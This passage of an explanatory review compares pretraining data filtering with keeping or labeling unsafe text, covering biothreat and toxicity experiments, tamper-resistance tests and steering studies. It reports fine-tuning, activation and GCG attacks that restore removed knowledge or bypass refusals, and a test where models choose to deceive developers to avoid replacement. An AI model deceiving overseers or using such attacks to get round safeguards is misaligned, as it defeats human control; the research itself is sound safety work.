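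Rathi and Radford increased the training data along with the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one about 84 times smaller, with about 21 million. That is much smaller than any model they trained, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the data, and its exact value shouldn't be given much weight.

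Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, because unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow, while filtered models have little medical text to learn from. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering made them slightly worse at biology but did not measurably reduce their skill in subjects further from medicine. When asked ordinary health questions, the filtered models often used medical words incorrectly, as in one answer that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

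The pattern also holds for protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They had the models predict how mutations would affect a protein and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. For other proteins, both kinds of model improved by the same amount.

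### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

EleutherAI's main claim in *Deep Ignorance* is that filtering makes models more resistant to tampering. To simulate an attack, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 biology papers from the same collection as the papers used for the test questions. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores on the biothreat proxy rose but remained clearly below the unfiltered model's.

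EleutherAI ran the same attack on circuit breaking, one of the best post-training defenses, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of fine-tuning returned the protected model to its original score. Overall, EleutherAI found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the post-training defenses. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. Many people who fine-tune open models mean no harm, and a company adapting one to its own documents could easily disable circuit breaking without noticing.

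Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the attacker put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt. An attack that directly adjusts a model's internal activity also succeeded against the filtered models on the version of the test that shows the answer options together. Combining filtering and circuit breaking worked better against both attacks than either defense alone.

EleutherAI describes its models as resistant but not immune to tampering, and concedes that 10,000 training steps isn't a lot. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end AI chip and costs around $50. The data may cost more. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the fairly harmless WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create, and predicts that dangerous material would be harder to put together. On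 this view, filtering mainly stops people who have enough computing power but no access to experts.

Filtering should work best where the deleted material is scarce. The protein experiment fits that idea, because viral protein sequences are available in public databases and fine-tuning on the deleted ones restored the lost skills almost completely. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, and less for smaller ones. Developers have used this kind of filtering on real models, including Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants.

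Measurements on medicine are less encouraging than EleutherAI's on biology. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of medical articles a model needed before its medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method meant to scramble a finished model's handling of one subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, but the one trained with document removal needed only 1.5 times as many. As models grew, matching the unfiltered model's loss took a smaller share of the original training, though that share fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

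In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used document filtering to remove the most medical fifth of the training data for a model with about one billion parameters. The model matched an unfiltered version after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel. EleutherAI's attack used 3,000 times as much text and still did not bring its filtered model up to the level of the unfiltered one.

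Much of this gap probably comes from what each team measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs facts to answer questions about virology. Medicine is also a broad subject that comes up in many kinds of ordinary text, so even a strict filter misses a lot of it. And a small unfiltered model doesn't know much medicine, so a filtered model can easily catch up with it. No single number describes how well filtering resists tampering.

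Glarou and Jaggi then added one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This is a small amount of the negative weighting that can ruin a policy. It raised the amount of text needed to catch up from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, with little damage to the model's general performance. In their smallest model, the same method only tripled the amount, so it may work better in larger models.

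EleutherAI also tried to improve on deletion by training models on false biology papers written by another AI, but this gave no clear benefit. In many cases it raised the models' scores on the biothreat proxy, perhaps because the papers made them more familiar with the subject.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing information alone explains why filtered models resist tampering.

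### When the dangerous material is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and a multiple-choice question that Claude wrote about each. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer from memory but other people would need the abstract to answer. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

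Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, which is another reason to combine it with filtering. But no defense worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

A serious objection to filtering is that a model may still find the removed material by searching the web, as many models now can. EleutherAI replies that if a search tool can find the dangerous material, so can the person using the model, and the model adds little. That seems only partly right. A beginner might find forty papers and understand none of them, while a capable model could explain how they fit together. The reply is stronger for information that is hard to find or unpublished.

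The weakness could even be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. EleutherAI suggests that the company could train one filtered model and give vetted biologists access to a library of the sensitive papers. Other users would get the same model without the library, so the company wouldn't have to train a second version.

Such a company would still need to keep the model everyone else uses away from dangerous web pages. If its controls can do that, they might also stop an unfiltered model from answering from memory. Filtering would then add less, and its remaining value would be as a backup in case the controls fail or someone steals the model.

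### Doubts from more capable models

The least encouraging result comes from OpenAI, which tested a much more capable model than EleutherAI's. The company halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, which scores similarly on general tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected o4-mini to do better at biology. But after they trained both models in the same way not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

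But a fact that appears in 200 documents still appears in about 100 after a dataset is halved, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the near-total removal that EleutherAI attempted. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's CBRN filters, since the two models may differ in many other ways. It does suggest that partial measures achieve little. Wallace and colleagues also found the result somewhat reassuring, because if doubling the biology data makes so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it.

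Even a strict filter will miss some passages, and language models can learn a surprising amount from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. This is part of their case for filtering tokens, since a filter that scores whole documents can easily miss a short dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document.

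A model might also work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. General chemistry, news reports and a few engineering principles together contain a good deal about explosives, even if no single page gives a recipe. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question, along with whether filtering can work at all for skills such as hacking, which have a lot in common with the skills used to defend computers.

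Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a test of Evo 2, whose developers had filtered viral genomes out of its training data. Researchers trained simple predictors on the model's internal activity to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. These did about as well as predictors trained on the activity of a model whose developers hadn't filtered its data. Both did poorly, with a correlation of only around 0.2, so they would be of little practical help to an attacker.

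Filtering may work relatively well for biological weapons, since laboratory protocols are hard to guess. But EleutherAI's models weren't trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. Their failure on a recall test doesn't show what a much stronger model could work out from the same filtered data, given time to reason.

### Knowledge and conduct

All these experiments removed knowledge. None tested whether deleting insults from the training data makes a model polite, or whether deleting logs of software agents acting recklessly makes an agent careful.

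*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works for precise facts but not for propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge.

EleutherAI also attacked models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and attacks that put a series of bad examples in the prompt still worked. The results are consistent with the explanation the team hypothesized but do not prove it.

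Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, sabotage their work or cheat in training. They hope this would make a model both less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it. The loss of capability would be like that from removing virology texts, because a model that has never read how developers catch cheating would find it harder to avoid getting caught. Their experiment did not test whether filtering would also make a model less inclined to misbehave.

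## The case for keeping unsafe text

People who want to keep toxic text in the training data argue that a model has to recognize harm before it can refuse to take part in it. Neo-Nazis, for example, use the number 88 as code for "Heil Hitler". If a user asks for a poster with the slogan "88 forever", a model that has read neo-Nazi posts may recognize what the poster is for, while one that hasn't may just help design it.

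The argument is weaker for hazardous knowledge, because a model can usually recognize a question about nerve gas from its words, without having learned how to make it. Rathi and Radford found that their models learned to refuse medical questions better after token removal than without filtering. They suggest that the models only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they hadn't. That wouldn't work for toxicity, since abuse often consists of ordinary words.

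Even for toxicity, it isn't obvious what kind of text a model needs in order to recognize it. An encyclopedia article can explain that 88 is neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler" without being abusive, so a filter that deleted abusive posts using the code but kept the article might do little harm to recognition. A company can also leave recognition to a separate classifier trained on toxic text, and keep that text out of the chatbot's training data.

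Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a short blog post about how to build an anti-racist language model, makes an early version of the argument. Wu imagines a developer who deletes all racist documents before training. A user can still ask the model for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model may well be able to write one because it has read plenty of essays and probably some statements similar to the claim. Wu instead proposes keeping the racist documents, treating pretraining as the stage where the model gains knowledge, and then fine-tuning the model to argue against the claim when asked for such an essay.

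Wu admits that this is more work, because the developer has to get good fine-tuning examples, probably with people's help, and decide how the model should respond. But filtering mostly postpones those decisions, and the desired responses may be rare in the remaining text. In what the post calls "a very imperfect analogy," Wu says parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than hide its existence.

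Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model could work out the intent behind a racist essay without having seen anything like it. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model would need fewer examples. For specialized knowledge such as medicine, experiments on filtering have so far shown the opposite. The prediction is more plausible for attitudes, which don't require specialized facts. But it also weakens the case for keeping racist text, because a model that can reconstruct a racist argument from ordinary writing can presumably recognize one too.

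Wu's post contains no experiments, and Wu claimed no strong opinion on what developers should do at the time.

### Toxicity detection after filtering

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the first large test of what models lose when toxic text is filtered out. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training data. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments, and deleted every document that scored above a threshold. They tested five thresholds, along with an inverse filter that deleted the least toxic documents.

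To measure detection, they tested whether models could tell abusive statements from harmless ones in four sets of examples. To measure generation, they had the models continue openings and counted how often the Perspective API rated the continuation as toxic. The table gives the results for C4, with changes relative to the unfiltered model. The last column is the score on the hardest detection test, the fourth round of DynaHate, a collection of examples that people wrote to fool classifiers.

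| Filter | Data kept | Change in detection | Change in toxic output | Hardest detection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic deleted) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% | 85.7 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 84.2 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 | 83.4 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% | 83.9 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% | 82.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% | 81.9 |
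| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% | 75.6 |

Stricter filters made the models less toxic but worse at detecting toxicity. The strictest filter cut toxic output by about half. Most of the loss in detection was on DynaHate, where the score on the hardest round fell by 8.6 points. On Toxigen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

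Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the training examples for each detection test before scoring it, which makes these losses more serious than they look. The filtered models did worse even though they had seen the same labeled examples of abuse as the unfiltered one. If they had only been unfamiliar with the task, fine-tuning should have closed the gap. A developer who filters first and hopes to teach the model about abuse later with a small, carefully chosen dataset may therefore not recover the lost performance.

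The kind of text a filter removes seems to matter more than the amount. Longpre and colleagues also tested a filter for writing quality, and the strictest version improved detection by 1.8% even though it deleted more than half of C4. The inverse filter also improved detection while deleting data. These results don't prove that the toxicity itself helps. Documents with high toxicity scores were on average longer and better written than the others, partly because novels contain swearing and sex, so losing the good writing may hurt a model as well as losing the abuse.

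The smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance, since Longpre and colleagues didn't repeat their training runs. They published two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one with the toxicity filter results and one with the quality filter results, and the two differ by 1.9 points on one detection test. The overall trend is more convincing than any single row, because detection got worse with every stricter threshold on both C4 and the Pile, a more varied collection that includes books and research papers. On the Pile, however, the strictest filter reduced detection by only 2.7%.

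Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 reduces toxic output by almost a quarter and detection by 1.6%, which seems worthwhile for a developer who mainly wants a polite model. Longpre and colleagues recommend putting detection first instead, because developers have other ways to reduce toxic output after pretraining and filtered models also did worse at answering ordinary questions. Their advice depends on whether those later methods work on a model trained on a lot of abusive text, which they did not test.

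### How concepts overlap inside a model

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their suspicion that a model with more toxic text in its pretraining data would be easier to make polite afterwards. Earlier research had suggested that post-training leaves a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text in place and only bypasses them. If developers can't remove the model's knowledge of toxicity, they might do better to make that knowledge clearer, so that they can find and suppress it.

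Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. For example, more abusive text produces activations further along the "toxicity" direction. A model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and some must overlap.

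Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. If v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

The dot product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another concept. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions also count as overlap.

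Entanglement matters for steering, where a developer shifts the activations along a concept's direction while the model is writing. If the directions for toxicity and informal language have a dot product of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from informal language, and the model may start to write in stiff, formal prose. With a dot product of 0.1, the activations would move only 1 unit away from informal language.

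One concept can become easier to steer while others become harder to steer. For example, if three concepts share a two-dimensional space and their directions are evenly spread, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the directions are only 20 degrees apart and the third is as far from both as possible, the third concept's entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two rise to 0.94.

Li and colleagues tested whether this depends on the training data by training tiny networks on artificial sequences of symbols. Three random processes generated the sequences, and each contributed four patterns for the network to learn. The network's activations had only four dimensions, so among the directions for the twelve patterns, at least one pair had to overlap by 0.43 or more. The researchers varied how much rarer one process was than the others and trained ten networks on each mixture.

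The patterns from that process were more entangled than the others when they were rare. As they became more common, their entanglement fell sharply toward the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model that rarely sees toxic text may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something else, so steering the model away from toxicity would do more damage.

The analogy has limits. The experiment concerned how common a pattern is and tested nothing specific to harm. It also showed a rare pattern becoming about as clear as the others, not unusually clear. Li and colleagues did not steer these networks, so the link between entanglement and control is inferred from geometry rather than measured.

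### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean text from C4. To this text they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each proportion.

The 4chan posts had little effect on general ability. Among models trained on equal amounts of text, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20% 4chan. The models also got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan rose, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' findings.

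Li and colleagues looked for the concept of toxicity inside the models using probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each of a model's 384 attention heads (small components that pass information between words), using 8,960 statements from Toxigen. Probes were more accurate on average for the model trained with 25% 4chan data than for the clean model, by between 0.67 and 1.18 points. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which is more useful for steering because steering targets only the best heads.

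This difference is small, and it doesn't measure entanglement, because a probe can read a concept accurately even if the concept's direction overlaps with several others. Li and colleagues also examined the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model, which is suggestive but weak evidence.

To make the models less toxic, they then tried a prompt asking for respectful language and, separately, steering at three strengths on the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of answers to favor the better one. They tested each version on 3,000 openings from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings that tend to draw out abuse.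 The Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan, which did best after steering. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Language loss: clean | Language loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
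| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Language loss is the model's loss on ordinary web text, and the size of any increase measures how much damage a treatment did. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7% at a loss of 2.60 and about 4% at 3.23.

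Without treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. Weak steering cut its Toxigen score from 49.5 to 16.3 and barely raised its language loss, while the same steering lowered the clean model's score only from 41.4 to 36.3.

At higher steering strengths, the comparison is less favorable to the 4chan model because the same nominal strength damaged it more. A fairer comparison is between versions with about the same language loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). The 4chan model still does much better on Toxigen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8 (lower is better), but it has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.3 against 13.3. Li and colleagues had trained their probes on Toxigen statements, which may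 be why steering worked so much better on that benchmark.

DPO provides stronger evidence, because developers use it routinely and the two models ended up with nearly the same language loss. After DPO, the 4chan model scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, less than half the clean model's 29.7. Adding 5% 4chan text gave about half of this improvement. Supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points on each test, but it still eliminated the 4chan model's initial handicap, which had been 15 points on RealToxicityPrompts.

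The steered models were least toxic when trained with 10% 4chan data. Larger shares made them more toxic, but still less so than the clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment.

### Objections to the 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues go too far in calling their work "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter out toxic text. They added 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens with no 4chan to 25.7 billion with 25%. Keeping the clean text constant ruled out its loss as a cause of any harm, but it also meant that the 4chan models trained for longer. When they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, they tested MMLU but not toxicity.

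The 4chan posts also differ from C4 in more than toxicity. They are short, informal and full of arguments, and the continuations that the Perspective API scored may resemble forum posts more than news articles. Li and colleagues did not train a model on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum posts. That comparison would show whether the abuse itself made the models easier to control or whether any lively conversation would have had the same effect.

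They also did not test the effect of removing the toxic text already on the web, which is the choice most developers face. In the version of C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, only 2.3% of the data scored above 0.95 for toxicity, and about 14% scored above 0.7. Leaving such text in may bring a smaller benefit than adding billions of words of concentrated abuse.

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic training data protects a model against attackers. For each of 200 harmful requests, they used GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that will make a model comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests against the clean model and 82% against the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%, respectively.

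The gap after steering is 15 requests out of 200, or about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of attacks as independent. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model more, leaving it with a language loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. Some of the attacks on it may have failed because it could no longer write coherently.

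The case for keeping toxic text is strongest for companies that run their models on their own servers. Anyone who downloads a model trained on toxic text can leave out the steering, just as they can undo other safety training, and the model would then be more toxic than one trained without that text.

### Evidence from other models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment on a much larger model. The closest parallel is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between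 two actions in situations where, for example, an AI could deceive its developers to avoid being replaced.

After pretraining, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model also trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose it 51% of the time. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO, but afterward the model trained on the extra stories chose the bad action less often than the one without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which more examples of bad behavior make it easier for post-training to target.

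Tice and colleagues' other results give less support to keeping unsafe text. Before post-training, the filtered model chose the bad action only 31% of the time, so removing the text had helped. Adding stories about well-behaved AI helped more, lowering the rate to 9%, and most of this advantage survived post-training. Some other ways of adding stories about misbehavior left models worse even after post-training. A developer who read these results would probably add good examples before keeping bad ones.

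*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) gives more support to the argument for exposure, though its models had only about a billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of a partly trained model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got harmful requests with unsafe draft answers, critiques and revisions. All the copies then went through the same fine-tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and refused about equally often.

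The researchers next applied DPO with general helpfulness data, which tends to make models refuse less. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on the harmful requests. Pythia-1B, a model from another family, showed a similar advantage. The advantage depended on the harmful material coming last in pretraining, and it nearly disappeared when this final stage was tiny compared with the earlier training.

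A copy trained instead on text about values and how AI models should behave got little or no protection. That fits the view that general text about good conduct can't replace harmful examples. But the text that worked also contained critiques and revisions, so Lu and colleagues can't tell whether the protection came from the harmful examples or from the explanations of what was wrong with them.

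## The case for keeping unsafe text but labeling it

If explaining what is wrong with a harmful text helps as much as the text itself, developers could keep unsafe text and label it as something the model shouldn't imitate, instead of deleting it or leaving it in unmarked. They would hope that the model learns to recognize threats and slurs from the labeled examples without picking up the habit of writing them.

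Korbak and colleagues argued in 2023 that filtering wastes text when good text is already scarce, and that less varied training data can make a model less robust and more biased. But ordinary pretraining teaches a model to reproduce whatever is in its data, so keeping the unwanted text required a different training method. They compared several such methods with filtering.

### Five alternatives to ordinary pretraining

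The models were small even for the time, with 124 million parameters, and each was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Korbak and colleagues set them three tasks, each scored automatically. For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For privacy, a program counted pieces of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, per character of text. For code, another program counted violations of the standard Python style guide.

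They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives on each task:

- Filtering deleted every document whose average score was too poor. The model then went through the remaining documents several times, so that it trained on as many tokens as the others.
- Conditional training put a control tag, "good" or "bad", in front of every sentence or line of code. About 1% of sentences had no tag, which made the model slightly better at handling ordinary text.
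- Unlikelihood training treated good sentences normally and trained the model away from bad ones.
- RWR and AWR weighted each sentence by the exponential of its reward or advantage.

Unlikelihood training needs a formula of its own. For each token a in a bad sentence, the model maximizes

log(1 − π(a | s))

This has a maximum of zero, reached when the token's probability is zero, so it avoids the problem with negative weights. But it lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence, so from "You are a worthless idiot" the model also learns not to write "You are a".

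Korbak and colleagues sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and ran the same scorers on them. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and was the best method on that task. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but barely improved privacy or code style. RWR and AWR improved the scores only slightly on all three tasks.

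"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" roughly measured each model's general ability by how closely its predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, or, on the code task, those of a related model. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on privacy and code style. RWR and AWR also reduced it a good deal. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between general ability and avoiding unwanted text on toxicity, and no method beat it on both in the other two tasks.

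However, the measure favors models trained in the same way as GPT-3, and the models ranked differently on a practical programming test. Given 100 attempts at each problem, only the filtered model did as well as the one with ordinary pretraining. Conditional training did no better than RWR or AWR on this test.

Korbak and colleagues also attacked the models. They had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, write prompts likely to draw out toxic replies, then used the most successful prompts as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the best prompt against the ordinary model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the best prompt against the conditional model. Unlikelihood training resisted the attacks best on toxicity but worst on privacy. No method stopped the attacks from improving, and the scores were still rising in the last round.

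### Labels from the start or added later

A developer could also pretrain normally and add the tags later, which would be much cheaper. Korbak and colleagues tested this by switching to conditional training after 50% or 90% of the data. Neither model did as well as the one trained with tags throughout. On the privacy task, where lower scores are better, the final scores were 0.0013 with tags from the start, 0.0018 with tags for the second half and 0.0023 with tags for the last tenth.

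In a post about the work, Korbak and colleagues suggest that it is easier to learn good behavior than to forget bad behavior, though they admit they lack strong evidence for this. Part of the gap may also come from introducing the tags late. Adding two new tags to a partly trained model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, and the shorter of the two late runs had only about 330 million tokens in total.

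### How fair the comparison with filtering was

In reply to questions about the post, Korbak and colleagues gave details that affect how to interpret the toxicity result. Only about the safest 5% of sentences got the "good" tag. The other 95% got the "bad" tag, though most of them must have been harmless. The filter kept the best 25% of documents, so the filtered model was trained on those documents four times.

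The experiment therefore compared tags with an extremely wasteful filter. Deleting the most toxic 5% of documents removes far less ordinary text than deleting 75%, and may reduce the model's abilities only slightly. The result shows that a model can learn from a large amount of text while imitating only a small, very clean part of it. It is much weaker evidence about whether the toxic sentences themselves were worth keeping.

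Tags were also more precise, since they applied to sentences while the filter applied to whole documents. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, calls this "an unfortunate mismatch" and explains that filtering single sentences would have made it harder to generate whole documents. The two methods have the same ideal solution when they use the same labels, so the finer labels may account for much of the difference between them.

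### Why reward weighting may do badly on text

Korbak and colleagues report that RWR and AWR performed poorly but don't explain why. Their published settings suggest some reasons, though these are inferences that nobody seems to have tested.

RWR's weights on the toxicity task varied too little to change much. The reward was minus the probability of toxicity, so it ran from −1 to 0, and the temperature β was 1. The most toxic sentence had a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, compared with 1 for a clean sentence. By the RWR formula, this lowers the chance of a toxic sentence in any given context by at most 63%. A sentence with a 1% chance of being toxic had a weight of 0.99, so it counted almost as much as a clean one. Conditional training tagged the same sentence "bad" because the cutoff was around 0.06%.

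The weights were even more uniform on the privacy task. A 100-character sentence containing one name has a reward of −0.01. RWR used a β of 10 on this task, which gives that sentence a weight of 0.999, so the training was almost the same as ordinary pretraining. AWR used a β of 0.1, so the same name lowered the sentence's weight by about 10%.

The loss of ability probably comes from a difference in batch size instead. A model updates its parameters after each batch of training examples. On the toxicity task, RWR and AWR used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made only a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of data. On the privacy task, every method used a batch size of 64. The table compares scores on GLUE, a set of language tests for which Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned each model.

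| Training method | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | GLUE, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 64 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the model trained with RWR on the toxicity task had learned little useful for these tests. With normal batches on the privacy task, AWR did as well as ordinary pretraining and RWR was only two points behind. This suggests that the large batches caused much of the drop in scores.

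The experiment by Korbak and colleagues is weak evidence against reweighting in general. With a β of 0.1 on the toxicity task, the most toxic sentences would have had a weight of about 0.00005, and RWR would have been close to a filter that deletes single sentences. However, they chose their settings after trying others, so sharper weights may have caused other problems.

### From tags to rewritten documents

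Later work made the labels more informative. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) compared labeling text with its raw toxicity score and labeling it with a plain-language instruction that indicated whether it was toxic. The instructions worked better. They lowered the probability of toxic output by up to 61% without hurting accuracy on five ordinary language tests, and they slightly improved the models' ability to detect biased statements. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, filtering for toxicity made models worse at detection.

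Developers may not need to label all of their training data. Korbak notes that Google got good results on toxicity by adding control tags to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model.

*Safety Pretraining* combined labels with rewriting to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model rewrote documents containing harmful material to keep the useful facts and explain why the behavior was dangerous. The worst documents became conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request. For example, instructions for picking a neighbor's lock might become a discussion of how locks fail and why breaking in is a crime, or a conversation in which the assistant politely declines to help.

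SafeLM was also trained on harmful documents in which a tag marking unsafe content was inserted at random, with a 5% chance at each position. When the model is in use, a procedure called SafeBeam generates several continuations at once and drops any in which the tag becomes a likely next token, so the tag's probability serves as a warning of harmful text.

### When to introduce the labeled material

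*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used SafeLM's data to test whether timing matters. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Three models started getting the rewritten documents, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and saw only safe text before that. A fourth trained on only safe text throughout, which is equivalent to filtering.

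With ordinary sampling, the filtered model was the least safe of the four before post-training. The models that started getting the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after they learned to follow instructions. When Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on math problems to test how well their safety training held up, it held up best in the model that started at 20%.

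SafeBeam usually worked best when the material was in the training data from the start. The exception was the GCG attack, against which SafeBeam did better when the material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training. Probes also separated safe text from harmful text most cleanly when the material was present from the start, particularly when the data included tags.

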